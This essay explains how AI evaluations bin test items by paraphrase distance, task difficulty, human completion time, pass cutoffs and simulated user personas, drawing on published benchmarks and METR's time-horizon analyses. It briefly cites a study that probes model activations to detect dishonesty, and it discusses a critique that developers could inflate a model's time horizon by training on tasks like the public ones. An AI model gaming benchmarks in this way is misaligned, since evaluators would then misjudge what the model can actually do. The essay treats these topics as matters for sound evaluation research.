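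Neither measure reflects that "money back" means "refund". Embedding models do better because they turn a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Testers usually compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. But wording also affects embeddings. Frank and Afli had a language model reword nine datasets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The embedding models' agreement with the ratings then fell by about 4 points on average, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

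People or language models can also rate similarity directly, for example from 0 to 5. Paraphrases with different edit distances can get similar ratings. When Frank and Afli compared three language models as paraphrasers, the models' average edit distances were 0.55, 0.63 and 0.81, but their average similarity ratings were 4.44, 4.39 and 4.26. Edit-distance bins 0.2 wide would separate the first average from the last, while rating bins one point wide would put all three together.

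Another option is to sort rewordings by type. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) uses three levels: replaced words, changed sentence structure, and translation into another language and back. The study tested a method for detecting dishonesty from a model's internal activity, scored so that 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The method scored almost exactly 1 on the original questions, but for Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.59, 0.59 and 0.58 on the three levels. Nearly all of the drop occurred at the mildest level, so a tester who compared only the three levels would see almost no effect of distance.

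### Where the meaning changes

Many testers discard paraphrases whose embedding similarity falls below a minimum, but they set different minimums. In *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* (2025), which is about turning questions into database queries, experts found that paraphrases above 0.6 kept their meaning. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, chose 0.75 after comparing several cutoffs with human judgements. *SPARTA* (2025) tried values from 0.5 to 0.9 and chose 0.825. A paraphrase with a similarity of 0.7 would meet the first cutoff but not the other two. *GSM-SEM* (2026) instead sets a maximum, discarding items above 0.85 as near-duplicates.

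Similarity scores from different embedding models are not directly comparable, because a score of 0.75 can mean something different in each model. Even a carefully chosen cutoff can let through many bad paraphrases. SPARTA's annotators judged that about a third of the rewordings accepted at its cutoff were not paraphrases.

Many studies therefore also ask a language model whether the meaning is the same, but that doesn't always work either. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models that control a simulated robot from written instructions. The paraphrases had to pass both a language model's judgement and an embedding cutoff. One of the researchers checked 240 of them without knowing their type and judged that 78 (32%) had changed the task.

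Li and colleagues' main result held when they counted only the valid paraphrases. Rewording the instruction had reduced the OpenVLA model's success rate from 85.6% to 47.6% on one set of tasks, and the losses stayed within their original 95% intervals. Small effects are more sensitive to this filtering. Faghih and colleagues measured how often a model's result on the original question differed from its most common result across the paraphrases. For GPT-4.1 mini, one of the best models tested, this happened on 2.7% of questions in a set of school mathematics problems. The figure halved to 1.35% when they kept only paraphrases that a second, stronger judge also accepted. The figures for weaker models changed much less, and the overall pattern was the same.

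The right threshold can also differ between languages. Frank and Afli decided in advance that an average human rating of at least 3 out of 5 was acceptable. They collected two ratings for each of 50 pairs in eight languages, and every language's average passed, from 3.34 for Hausa to 4.43 for Arabic. However, only 70% of the Hausa pairs were rated 3 or higher, compared with 84% for Swahili and French, and 13% of the Hausa pairs were rated 0. Without a filter, a tester could blame a model for errors in Hausa that the paraphraser caused. A filter at 3 would remove 30% of the Hausa tests, leaving less evidence for that language than for the others.

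### What studies of rewording found

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, ran one of the largest experiments. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and tested 34 models. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 28 of the 34 did clearly worse, five did about the same and one did better. The models' ranking hardly changed. On average, a model gave at least two different answers to 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

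Lunardi and colleagues did not bin the paraphrases by distance or filter them by meaning, so their results can't show whether the losses came from all rewordings or mainly from distant or faulty ones. The number of different answers rose steadily as they added wordings, which they take as a sign of good paraphrases. But adding a wording can never reduce that number, so it would also have risen if some paraphrases had changed the question.

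Chataigner and colleagues sorted paraphrases into five types and then filtered them. The types were changed prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, formal style, and African American English. For comparison, they also generated paraphrases without specifying a type. They tested nine models, released between 2023 and 2025, on MMLU and on BBQ, a test of social bias.

The overall averages were similar whether or not the paraphrase type was specified, but they hid effects in opposite directions. Across all five types, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on BBQ fell by only 0.12% relative to the original wording. Formal style raised it by 1.9%, while synonyms lowered it by 1.6%. For Gemma 3 12B, changing the voice lowered accuracy by 7.3% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation. When the paraphrase type was not specified, these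 changes were −3.5% and +0.2%.

Bins based on edit distance could also have hidden such differences, because replacing a preposition and replacing a verb with a synonym count as equally large edits. The filter also limits the study's conclusions. Human annotators judged only 43% of the voice changes it accepted to be valid. When no paraphrase of a sentence passed, the researchers kept the original, which reduces the measured effect of rewording.

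Frank and Afli didn't bin by distance either. They used their rating threshold to check a sample, not to discard individual pairs. In a first analysis on one dataset, the paraphraser with the largest average edit distance of the three caused the largest drop for four of the five embedding models. This fits the idea that distance matters, but the paraphrasers may also differ in style or accuracy. Comparing near and distant paraphrases from the same paraphraser would be a better test.

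Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, kept distance continuous. They trained a small language model to write paraphrases that preserve a question's meaning but lead other models to answer wrongly. Another model filtered the paraphrases with a yes-or-no judgement. They then measured the distance between a model's internal representations of the original and reworded questions, and measured it again with the model's answers attached. Adding the answers increased the distance in most failures, but reduced it or barely changed it in most successes.

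The second distance can't be used to draw bins before a test, because it depends on the answer. A wrong answer also tends to increase the distance because it differs from the right one. Binning the paraphrases by length would have helped little, since the word counts of those that caused failures overlapped heavily with the word counts of those that didn't. A tester who binned only by length could have concluded that wording hardly mattered.

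Most of these results come from models that are now one or more generations old. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored memories about a user, includes several models from late 2025. Rewording 50 test cases changed the failure rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 34% and that of Gemini 3 Pro from 68% to 76% on one task. GPT-5.2 stayed at 52% on another. The largest of these changes is a net difference of four cases. Many individual results can also change while the overall rate stays the same. In Faghih and colleagues' tests on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3 1.7B was as accurate on the original questions as by majority vote over the paraphrases, but its result changed on 23% of the questions.

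Rewording can also improve results. Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, had models translate mathematical statements into code that a proof checker can read. With paraphrased statements, the share of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first attempts that the checker could process rose from 37% to 47% on one benchmark. Moore and Shah treated average similarities of 62–78% as high enough to preserve the meaning. However, they generated the paraphrases from the correct code, so the new wordings may have been closer to the expected answer than the originals.

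### How filtering changes the figures

If failures become more common with distance, discarding distant paraphrases raises the pass rate. It also shortens the range the tests have to cover. In the 600-test example, excluding paraphrases at a distance of 0.5 or more would raise the pooled pass rate from 94.7% to 97.3% and coverage in tenths from 80% to 100%, without any change to the assistant.

Instructions to a paraphraser can have the same effect as a filter. Li and colleagues told theirs to keep every reference to an object, and the resulting paraphrases lowered one robot model's score by 10.4 points on a set of tasks. LIBERO-Para, an earlier benchmark based on the same tasks, also changed the names of objects, and its paraphrases lowered the same model's score by about 33 points. A user might well say "cup" where the training instruction used "mug", so testing with the narrower range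 of paraphrases could make the robot look much more reliable than it would be in use.

Still, testers have a good reason to filter. The expected answer to "Please refund my last order" is wrong for "Please don't refund my last order". If the second sentence stays in the test set with the first one's expected answer, an assistant that correctly withholds the refund fails, and one that ignores "don't" passes. *SCORE* (2026) makes the same distinction for questions about natural hazards. It looks for answers that stay the same when only the wording changes, but change when the question names a different hazard or place.

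The filter's strictness should depend on its purpose. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) accepts losing some valid paraphrases because false ones do more harm in training data. In a test, a strict filter could remove the unusual but valid wordings on which the system is most likely to fail.

The refund example suggests that it is better to filter rewordings by meaning before binning them by edit distance. A cutoff on edit distance can't remove "Please don't refund my last order", which is close to the original but invalid, and still keep "I'd like my money back for the thing I just bought", which is distant but valid. The company could have people judge whether each rewording asks for the same thing, before anyone sees the assistant's answers. It could then bin the valid ones by edit distance and keep the others as separate tests with new expected answers.

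The tester also has to remove rejected paraphrases from the total, not just from the failures. Yu and colleagues divide the number of failures by all the questions a model originally answered correctly, so a paraphrase that changes the meaning has the same effect as a pass. Llama 3.1 8B's failure rate on TruthfulQA was 55% with their trained paraphraser and 34% with the untrained version. But 87% of the trained version's paraphrases kept the meaning, compared with 65% of the untrained version's. If those shares also apply to the questions Llama had answered correctly, the failure rates among valid paraphrases were about 63% and 53%, which reduces the gap from 21 points to about 10.

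### Scoring a set of paraphrases

A tester who has several paraphrases of each question can combine the results in at least three ways. The average score is the share of paraphrases that the system answers correctly, usually averaged over questions. The all-correct score counts a question only if the system answers every paraphrase correctly. The any-correct score counts it if the system answers at least one correctly. A worst-paraphrase score uses the lowest result for each question, so it equals the all-correct score on pass/fail tests.

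One of these scores can rise while another falls. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on their paraphrases and tested it on SimpleQuestions, a set of factual questions. They generated eight paraphrases of each question and kept those that preserved its meaning.

| Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 21.2% | 26.4% |
| All correct | 6.1% | 16.9% |
| Any correct | 38.3% | 35.4% |

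The all-correct score nearly tripled, while the any-correct score fell. The model had become more consistent, but there were fewer questions it could answer in at least one wording.

The average is the best of the three scores for estimating how often a customer gets a correct answer, if the paraphrases resemble what customers write. The all-correct score suits a requirement that everyone who asks for the same thing gets the same treatment. Faghih and colleagues use the any-correct score as a sign of what a model knows but doesn't reliably retrieve. They argue that lucky guesses are rare when a model must write out its answer. The score would mislead on multiple-choice tests, because a model guessing independently among four options on six wordings would be right at least once 82% of the time.

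The all-correct score depends heavily on the number of paraphrases. If each one has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, the expected all-correct score is 90% with one paraphrase, 59% with five and 35% with ten, while the expected average stays at 90%.

Paraphrases of the same question tend to pass or fail together, so the score falls more slowly as paraphrases are added than it would if failures were independent. On SimpleQuestions, GPT-5, a model from 2025, failed on 9.9% of Yu and colleagues' single paraphrases, counting only questions it had originally answered correctly. With five paraphrases, it failed at least once on 26% of the questions. If the failures had been independent, that figure would have been about 41%.

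A filter therefore affects the all-correct score even if it removes paraphrases at random. Faghih and colleagues' standard filter left an average of 8.44 paraphrases per question, and one of their stricter filters left 4.37. If each paraphrase failed independently 10% of the time, that reduction alone would raise the all-correct score from about 41% to 63%.

If a question passes only when the assistant answers all its paraphrases in a bin correctly, bins with more paraphrases per question tend to score lower. Suppose each question has 20 paraphrases in a bin near the original wording and two in a distant bin, and each paraphrase has an independent 10% chance of failing. The all-correct scores would be about 12% and 81%, so the assistant would seem far less reliable near the original wording, although it is equally reliable in both bins. Splitting a bin can only raise this score or leave it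 the same, provided that every question still has paraphrases in each part. For example, a system that fails one of a question's ten paraphrases fails the question if all ten are in one bin, but passes it in four of five bins if each bin contains two.

To compare bins fairly, a tester can calculate the score for the same number of paraphrases in each. If a question has *n* paraphrases in a bin and the system answers *c* of them correctly, the chance that it is right on all of *m* paraphrases picked at random from the bin is

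C(c, m) ÷ C(n, m)

where C again counts combinations. A system that is right on nine of ten paraphrases scores 80% for *m* = 2 and 50% for *m* = 5. The tester then averages this over the questions in each bin. The bin with the fewest paraphrases per question limits how large *m* can be, so a company that wants to know whether the assistant handles five unusual wordings of the same request has to write at least five for each request.

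## Binning tasks by difficulty

The difficulty of a task depends on who attempts it, so testers can't compute it directly as they can the distance between two wordings. They use at least four scales: expert labels, the time a person needs, a difficulty estimated from the results of many models, and the share of models that solve the task. A task can be easy on one scale and hard on another, so changing the scale can change results as much as moving the boundaries between bins.

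### Expert labels and human time

Expert difficulty labels are easy to collect, but they may not match how difficult the questions are for models. *AraLingBench* (Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 models on 150 multiple-choice questions about Arabic grammar, spelling and related skills. Three annotators rated the difficulty of each question, and the majority rating became its label. The models' median accuracy was 58% on the 50 easy questions, 50% on the 74 medium ones and 54% on the 26 hard ones.

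Zbib and colleagues suggest that some hard questions use constructions that are common in training data. Chance could also explain the rise in scores from medium to hard questions. With 26 hard questions, each answer is worth 3.8 percentage points, so 13 correct answers give a score of 50% and 14 give 54%. One model, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 73% on hard questions and 50% on medium ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time, so one or two such cases among 35 models would not be surprising. Still, if the hard questions had been much harder for these models, the median score should have dropped.

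Human measures of difficulty also poorly match difficulty for models on larger datasets. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared several human measures with difficulties estimated from thousands of models on six datasets. Most of the human measures had little or no positive correlation with the estimates. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with estimated difficulty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but −0.08 on MATH, a harder set.

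Human completion time is measured in a unit everyone understands and ranges from seconds to days, but it depends on who does the task. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, times skilled contractors who are new to each task. Someone who already knew the codebase would often be faster. METR estimates a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. An arithmetic mean would make these estimates about 25% longer on average. METR leaves out failed attempts, and counting them as evidence that a task takes longer would also raise the estimates.

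The timings are noisy too. In a March 2026 analysis, METR estimated that 80% of single timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For tasks without a usable timing, a researcher estimates the length, and 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four. A task that really takes an hour could therefore easily be recorded as taking 20 minutes or three hours. With cuts at 45 and 90 minutes, the first value would put the task in a bin below the correct one, and the second would put it in a bin above.

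### Difficulty estimated from models

*Item response theory* (IRT), which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test-takers together. In the version that Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, use, the probability that model *j* solves task *i* is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)))

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the task's difficulty, and aᵢ is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If aᵢ is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and one a unit below has a 27% chance. The simpler Rasch model, which Kordi and colleagues use, gives every task the same discrimination.

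If every model attempts every task, the Rasch model puts the tasks in the same order as the share of models that solve them. IRT helps when different models attempted different tasks. Suppose two tasks were each solved by 60% of the models that attempted them, but only strong models attempted the second. IRT would rate the second task as harder. Missing results are common. Liu and colleagues had results for only 51% of the possible pairs of models and tasks. When they removed half of those results at random, the tasks stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

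IRT difficulty has no natural unit or zero, so a cut at a difficulty of 1.5 has no meaning outside the analysis that produced it. Liu and colleagues relate the scale to the time humans take to complete tasks. On METR's tasks, each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. They then used this relationship to predict human times on other benchmarks from the models' results. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded time.

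### Using the same models twice

Testers who derive difficulty from models' results can end up measuring their own choice of cutoffs. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) present CMiLBench, a benchmark in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur, in *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice*. They tested 14 models and divided the questions with a single right answer into five levels by how many models answered correctly. The last column below follows from how the levels are defined.

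| Level | Models that answered correctly | Average accuracy of the 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 12–14 | 86–100% |
| Easy | 9–11 | 64–79% |
| Medium | 6–8 | 43–57% |
| Hard | 3–5 | 21–36% |
| Very hard | 0–2 | 0–14% |

They then report that the same 14 models do worse at each higher level, and take this as evidence that the levels capture how complex the tasks are. But the levels were set using those models' results, so the average has to fall from each level to the next, whatever the questions are like.

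When questions are binned by how many models answer them correctly, average accuracy falls from the easiest bin to the hardest even if the models are guessing. Suppose 14 models guess the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions. By chance, about 6 questions would count as very easy (with average accuracy of about 87%), 206 as easy (68%), 576 as medium (50%), 206 as hard (32%) and 6 as very hard (13%). If the models guessed again on the same questions, accuracy would be about 50% in every bin.

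The levels in CMiLBench surely reflect some real differences in difficulty, and their definition doesn't force every model's score to decline. But we can't tell from the decline in the average how much of the pattern is real. The same problem affects the finding that commercial models scored 1.2 times as much as open ones on easy items and 2.8 times as much on very hard ones. When at most two of 14 models answer a question correctly, those two will usually be among the strongest, so a large ratio partly results from how the levels are defined.

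A tester can avoid the problem by setting the difficulty levels with one group of models and testing another. Kordi and colleagues did this to check their bins. They used models from a public leaderboard to divide each dataset into ten equal-sized bins, then tested Qwen3 models, which had played no part in setting the difficulties. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest bin to the hardest. The binning did not guarantee this result, so it is evidence that the order carries over to other models.

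Converting difficulty to minutes doesn't remove the circularity. If a tester predicts human times from models' results, as BRIDGE does, and then reports that the same models fail more often on "longer" tasks, those failures were already used to estimate the times.

### The OSWorld 2.0 example

*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) is a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts spread over several applications. It bins tasks by how long they take a human. Two annotators each gave a time range for every task, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the two midpoints. For example, answers of "1–2 hours" and "2–5 hours" have midpoints of 90 and 210 minutes, which give a geometric mean of about 137 minutes. This is also one of the cuts between bins.

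The table shows results for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. The numbers of passes follow from the published rates.

| Human time (minutes) | Tasks | Passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 25 | 6 | 24.0% |
| 45 to under 90 | 21 | 4 | 19.0% |
| 90 to under 137 | 24 | 4 | 16.7% |
| 137 to under 163 | 21 | 1 | 4.8% |
| 163 to 360 | 17 | 0 | 0.0% |

The passes add up to 15, while another table in the paper counts 14, a difference too small to affect what follows.

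In the last row, GPT-5.5 fails all 17 tasks over 163 minutes. A company that wants to use the model cares about its true pass rate on tasks like these. If that rate were 16%, the model would still fail all 17 about one time in 20. The next table starts the last bin at three different cutoffs and gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on the true pass rate for each.

| Last bin starts at | Tasks | Passes | Pass rate | Upper bound |
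|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 62 | 5 | 8.1% | 16% |
| 137 minutes | 38 | 1 | 2.6% | 12% |
| 163 minutes | 17 | 0 | 0.0% | 16% |

The results "fails everything over 163 minutes" and "passes 8% of tasks over 90 minutes" have the same upper bound, although the first sounds much worse.

The researchers divided the tasks at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of human time, then added a cut at the 85th percentile, 163 minutes, because the longest bin held too many tasks. Their paper reports that completion fell to zero in the final bin for all four models shown. With only the quartile cuts, the final bin would have started at 137 minutes, and three of the four models would have passed at least one task in it. The zero completion rate therefore depends on the extra cut, although splitting a large bin was reasonable and completion declines with task length either way.

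All four models failed the same 17 tasks, which is weaker evidence than 68 separate failures would be. The models could all have failed because those tasks share an obstacle other than length, such as precise video editing.

Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers group the tasks differently, with cuts at 30 minutes and two hours. They call a task easy for agents if five models' average score on it was above 0.7, and hard if the average was below 0.3. Only 11.1% of the tasks that are easy for people are easy for agents, and 44.4% are hard for them. The researchers take this as a sign that agents have trouble with things people do effortlessly, such as closing a pop-up window that moves. That may be right, but the percentages fit a group of just nine tasks, with one easy for agents and four hard.

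### Time horizons

A tester can avoid cutting human time at all by fitting a curve to the results. METR does this to calculate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the curve predicts a given success rate. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the predicted probability of success is

P = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

METR estimates two numbers for each model. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because a task of that length has a predicted success rate of exactly 50%. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the formula for an 80% success rate gives

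80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, the 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6. A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model can work. Models usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

The curve uses every task, so it doesn't depend on a handful of tasks in one bin. But fitting it requires three assumptions that binning doesn't. The first is that human time is the only property of a task that affects the chance of success. The second is that doubling a task's length always changes the log-odds of success by the same amount, whether from 5 to 10 minutes or from 5 to 10 hours. The third is that success approaches 100% on very short tasks.

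METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current estimates, shows that tasks that take people similar amounts of time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The result is therefore predictable for most of these tasks, though not from their length, and a 50% success rate at that length doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance on each task.

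Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. In January 2026, METR reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision than for its software and research tasks. A company therefore can't use a horizon of several hours on software to judge whether the model can handle a two-hour expense claim.

The curve doesn't remove the need for enough tasks at each length when the required reliability is high. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each time bucket. This is consistent with the usual calculation for a single bin, where 300 passes in a row rule out failure rates above about 1%. Fewer than 1% of the tasks could contain errors that make them impossible to pass, because if 2% did, even a perfect model would never reach 99%.

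### How much the horizon depends on the analysis

METR's March 2026 analysis recalculated the horizons in many ways. Opus 4.6's horizon varied the most because it was closest to the upper end of the task suite, which has no tasks over 30 hours.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes changed to passes | About 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | About 8 h 20 min |
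| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is surprising because changing failures to passes lowered the model's 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that take a person only a few minutes. A steep curve would give these failures a probability near zero, so the fit flattens the curve, which raises the predicted pass rates for very long tasks. When the short failures are changed to passes, the curve can fall more steeply and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon, by contrast, almost doubled to more than two hours.

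Using one slope for all models predicted results on left-out groups of tasks better than the standard method did, so that row is a serious alternative. The noise correction is much less certain. METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to lengths without noise. It could not rule out any correction from zero to 60%.

Removing the public tasks had the largest effect of any change in the table. Only 34 of the suite's roughly 230 tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Opus 4.6 did very well on these five, and on one it succeeded every time where its predecessor had always failed. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the result simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

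METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. The time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The alternative analyses generally gave results inside such intervals. This supports the method, but only weakly, because intervals this wide would include most reasonable answers.

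By August 2026, METR's page listed one later addition that had tested the limits of the task suite further, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR added it on 8 May with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In October 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) described the plot as having ended with that model.

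Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve *f* that can only stay level or rise:

log-odds of success = αⱼ − β f(log t)

Here αⱼ is the ability of model *j*, and *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, they found that *f* was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

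The flexible version predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 period. The curves were almost the same for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for tasks longer than those in the suite.

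They also checked how consistent the models were on individual tasks. If runs of the same task were independent and the shared-slope curve were right, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Eight runs of one task are therefore much weaker evidence than single runs of eight tasks. Similarly, ten runs of one wording provide little evidence about other wordings in a bin.

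### The criticism about few long tasks

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post by shash42, pointed out that the leading models' horizons had stayed between one and four hours that year, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. One or two more successes in that range could noticeably change a model's horizon. The topics were also public, so a developer could train on similar problems, whether or not it meant to raise its model's horizon.

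The post gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the curve. There were only six such tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspected that Anthropic had avoided training on that subject for safety reasons. If the six tasks are a random sample, failing all of them is compatible with a true success rate of up to 39%.

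The post also argued that the exponential trend comes almost automatically from the logistic curve. A METR employee disagreed and showed that a straight-line fit also gives an exponential trend. The employee said the trend arises because the tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of human time and the models' scores on them rise at a steady rate. Another commenter used only tasks near each length, without assuming any curve, and got wider intervals but a similar trend. After seeing these results, shash42 leaned towards thinking that the logistic fit doesn't matter.

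METR accepted the point about the number of tasks. One of the original paper's authors named it in the discussion as a main limitation, and a month later METR wrote that the lack of tasks over two hours was becoming a problem. METR argued that the important result was the long-run trend, with the horizon doubling every six to seven months, rather than any particular model's horizon.

Both sides are largely right because they are defending different claims. At that rate of growth, an error of a factor of two equals six or seven months of growth. That matters little for a six-year trend, but it is too large for deciding which of two recent models is better. The concern about training on similar tasks is harder to answer, since it could affect every recent model in the same direction, and fitting a different curve or widening the interval would not reveal it.

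### Turning scores into passes

Pass rates also depend on the score required to pass. OSWorld 2.0 checks an average of about 27 points per task and gives partial credit. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 took 493 steps to file an expense claim and scored 0.76, losing credit for some details and for missing images. The benchmark's main measure counts only a score of 1.00 as a pass, so this run fails, as would one that did nothing.

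The cut can even reverse a ranking. The table shows two models that could both take several actions per step.

| Model | Tasks passed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

Opus 4.7 is clearly ahead if only perfect results count, and very slightly behind if partial credit does.

With a cut at 1.00, a model passes a task only if it gets every checkpoint right, just as the all-correct score for paraphrases requires a correct answer to every wording. This magnifies small differences in accuracy near the top. If a task had 27 independent checkpoints, a model that got each one right 95% of the time would pass only 25% of the time, while a model at 99% would pass 76% of the time.

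The cut may also exaggerate the effect of task length. If longer tasks have more checkpoints, the pass rate will fall with length even when the model is just as accurate at each one. This may explain some of the decline in OSWorld 2.0, where partial scores stayed high on the longest tasks while the pass rate fell to zero. Whether the pass rate or the partial score is more useful depends on the work. An expense claim with a wrong amount may be worthless, while a video edit that misses one frame could still save someone most of the effort.

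For tasks without a single right answer, CMiLBench sets difficulty levels by the models' scores, with different cutoffs for different kinds of task. An average score of 35% of the maximum makes a reading task easy, a translation task medium and an open question hard. The cutoffs needn't match, because the scores come from different measures, but readers can't assume that "hard" means the same thing throughout the benchmark.

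Liu and colleagues made several such cuts when they prepared data for BRIDGE, because their version of IRT needs a yes-or-no result for every model and task. METR had run each task several times, and Liu and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least half of a model's runs succeeded. A model with four successes in eight runs therefore gets the same result as one with eight, while a model with three gets the same as one with none.

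One study used MLE-bench, which has AI agents enter past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, and counted three separate tasks for each of 38 competitions: producing a valid entry, scoring above the median on the public leaderboard, and scoring well enough to win a medal. Suppose an agent produces 38 valid entries, of which 15 score above the median and 8 would win medals. Its pass rate is 100%, 39% or 21%, depending on the task, and 54% if a tester pools all 114 results. The pooled figure also looks more precise than it is, because the three results for each competition come from the same entry.

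The criterion for passing also changes a task's difficulty. Liu and colleagues estimate that a person would need much less time to produce just a valid entry than one that beats the median or wins a medal. A tester who bins by estimated human time could therefore put the same competition in a short bin under one criterion and a long bin under another. Relaxing the criterion would then raise the overall pass rate but not necessarily the rate in the long bin, because the new passes would count as successes on short tasks.

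## Grouping users into personas

The same refund request can come from a customer who gives the order number at once or from one who writes "help pls" and gives up after two questions. Testers can't recruit real people for every test, so they write *personas*, descriptions of imagined users. A language model usually plays the persona and talks to the system under test. Each persona is a cell, and testers report how many personas the tests included and how often the system succeeded with each.

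### Named profiles and trait vectors

The simplest approach is a short list of named profiles, such as "angry customer" or "first-time buyer". These are easy to explain, but most of the persona's behaviour then depends on the model that plays it, because the label specifies so little. The alternative is a trait vector, a list of numbers for traits such as patience and politeness, which can describe far more kinds of user.

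Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation*, combine the two. They start from eight named profiles, including "tech-savvy", "budget-conscious" and "error-prone". Each profile has a base value between 0 and 1 for 12 behavioural traits. Their generator turns a profile into a simulated user in five steps:

1. It draws six demographic facts at random, such as age group and country.
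2. It adds random noise to each trait, with a standard deviation of 0.08.
3. It sets five emotions and shifts them to suit the situation. A disputed charge, for example, adds 0.25 to frustration.
4. It converts each trait and emotion to "low" (below 0.35), "medium" or "high" (0.70 and above), and gives the model a written instruction to match.
5. It checks seven rules about pairs of traits. If digital literacy and domain knowledge are both at least 0.70, for example, the model also gets an instruction to ask specific, technical questions.

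In about 49,000 simulated conversations, the agents under test achieved the user's goal 51.2% of the time with budget-conscious users and 67.0% with "tier-1" users, who are knowledgeable and cooperative. This spread of 15.8 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. Even with only 400 conversations per profile, the minimum in this comparison, eight equally easy profiles would typically differ by about 7 points from best to worst.

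### How the cuts change the spread

The cuts that define personas come before the tests, so moving one changes what the simulated user does. In the 600-test example, moving a cut only re-sorted results the company already had.

The tech-savvy profile has base values of 0.95 for digital literacy and 0.85 for domain knowledge. The rule for technical questions requires 0.70 on both traits, and with the noise, about 97% of tech-savvy users meet it. If the rule required 0.85 on both, only about 45% would. Suppose the agent succeeds with 70% of the users who meet the rule and get its instruction, and 60% of those who don't (both figures are invented). Raising the threshold would then lower the profile's success rate from 69.7% to 64.5%. If it was the best profile before and after, the spread would shrink by about 5 points, although neither the agent nor the profile's name changed.

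The rules and the buckets also use different cutoffs. A user with a patience of 0.38 and an assertiveness of 0.65 is "medium" on both traits, but still triggers a rule that makes the user escalate quickly when blocked. Noise also moves about 15% of traits into a different bucket from the one specified in their profile, or nearly two of the 12 traits in a typical conversation.

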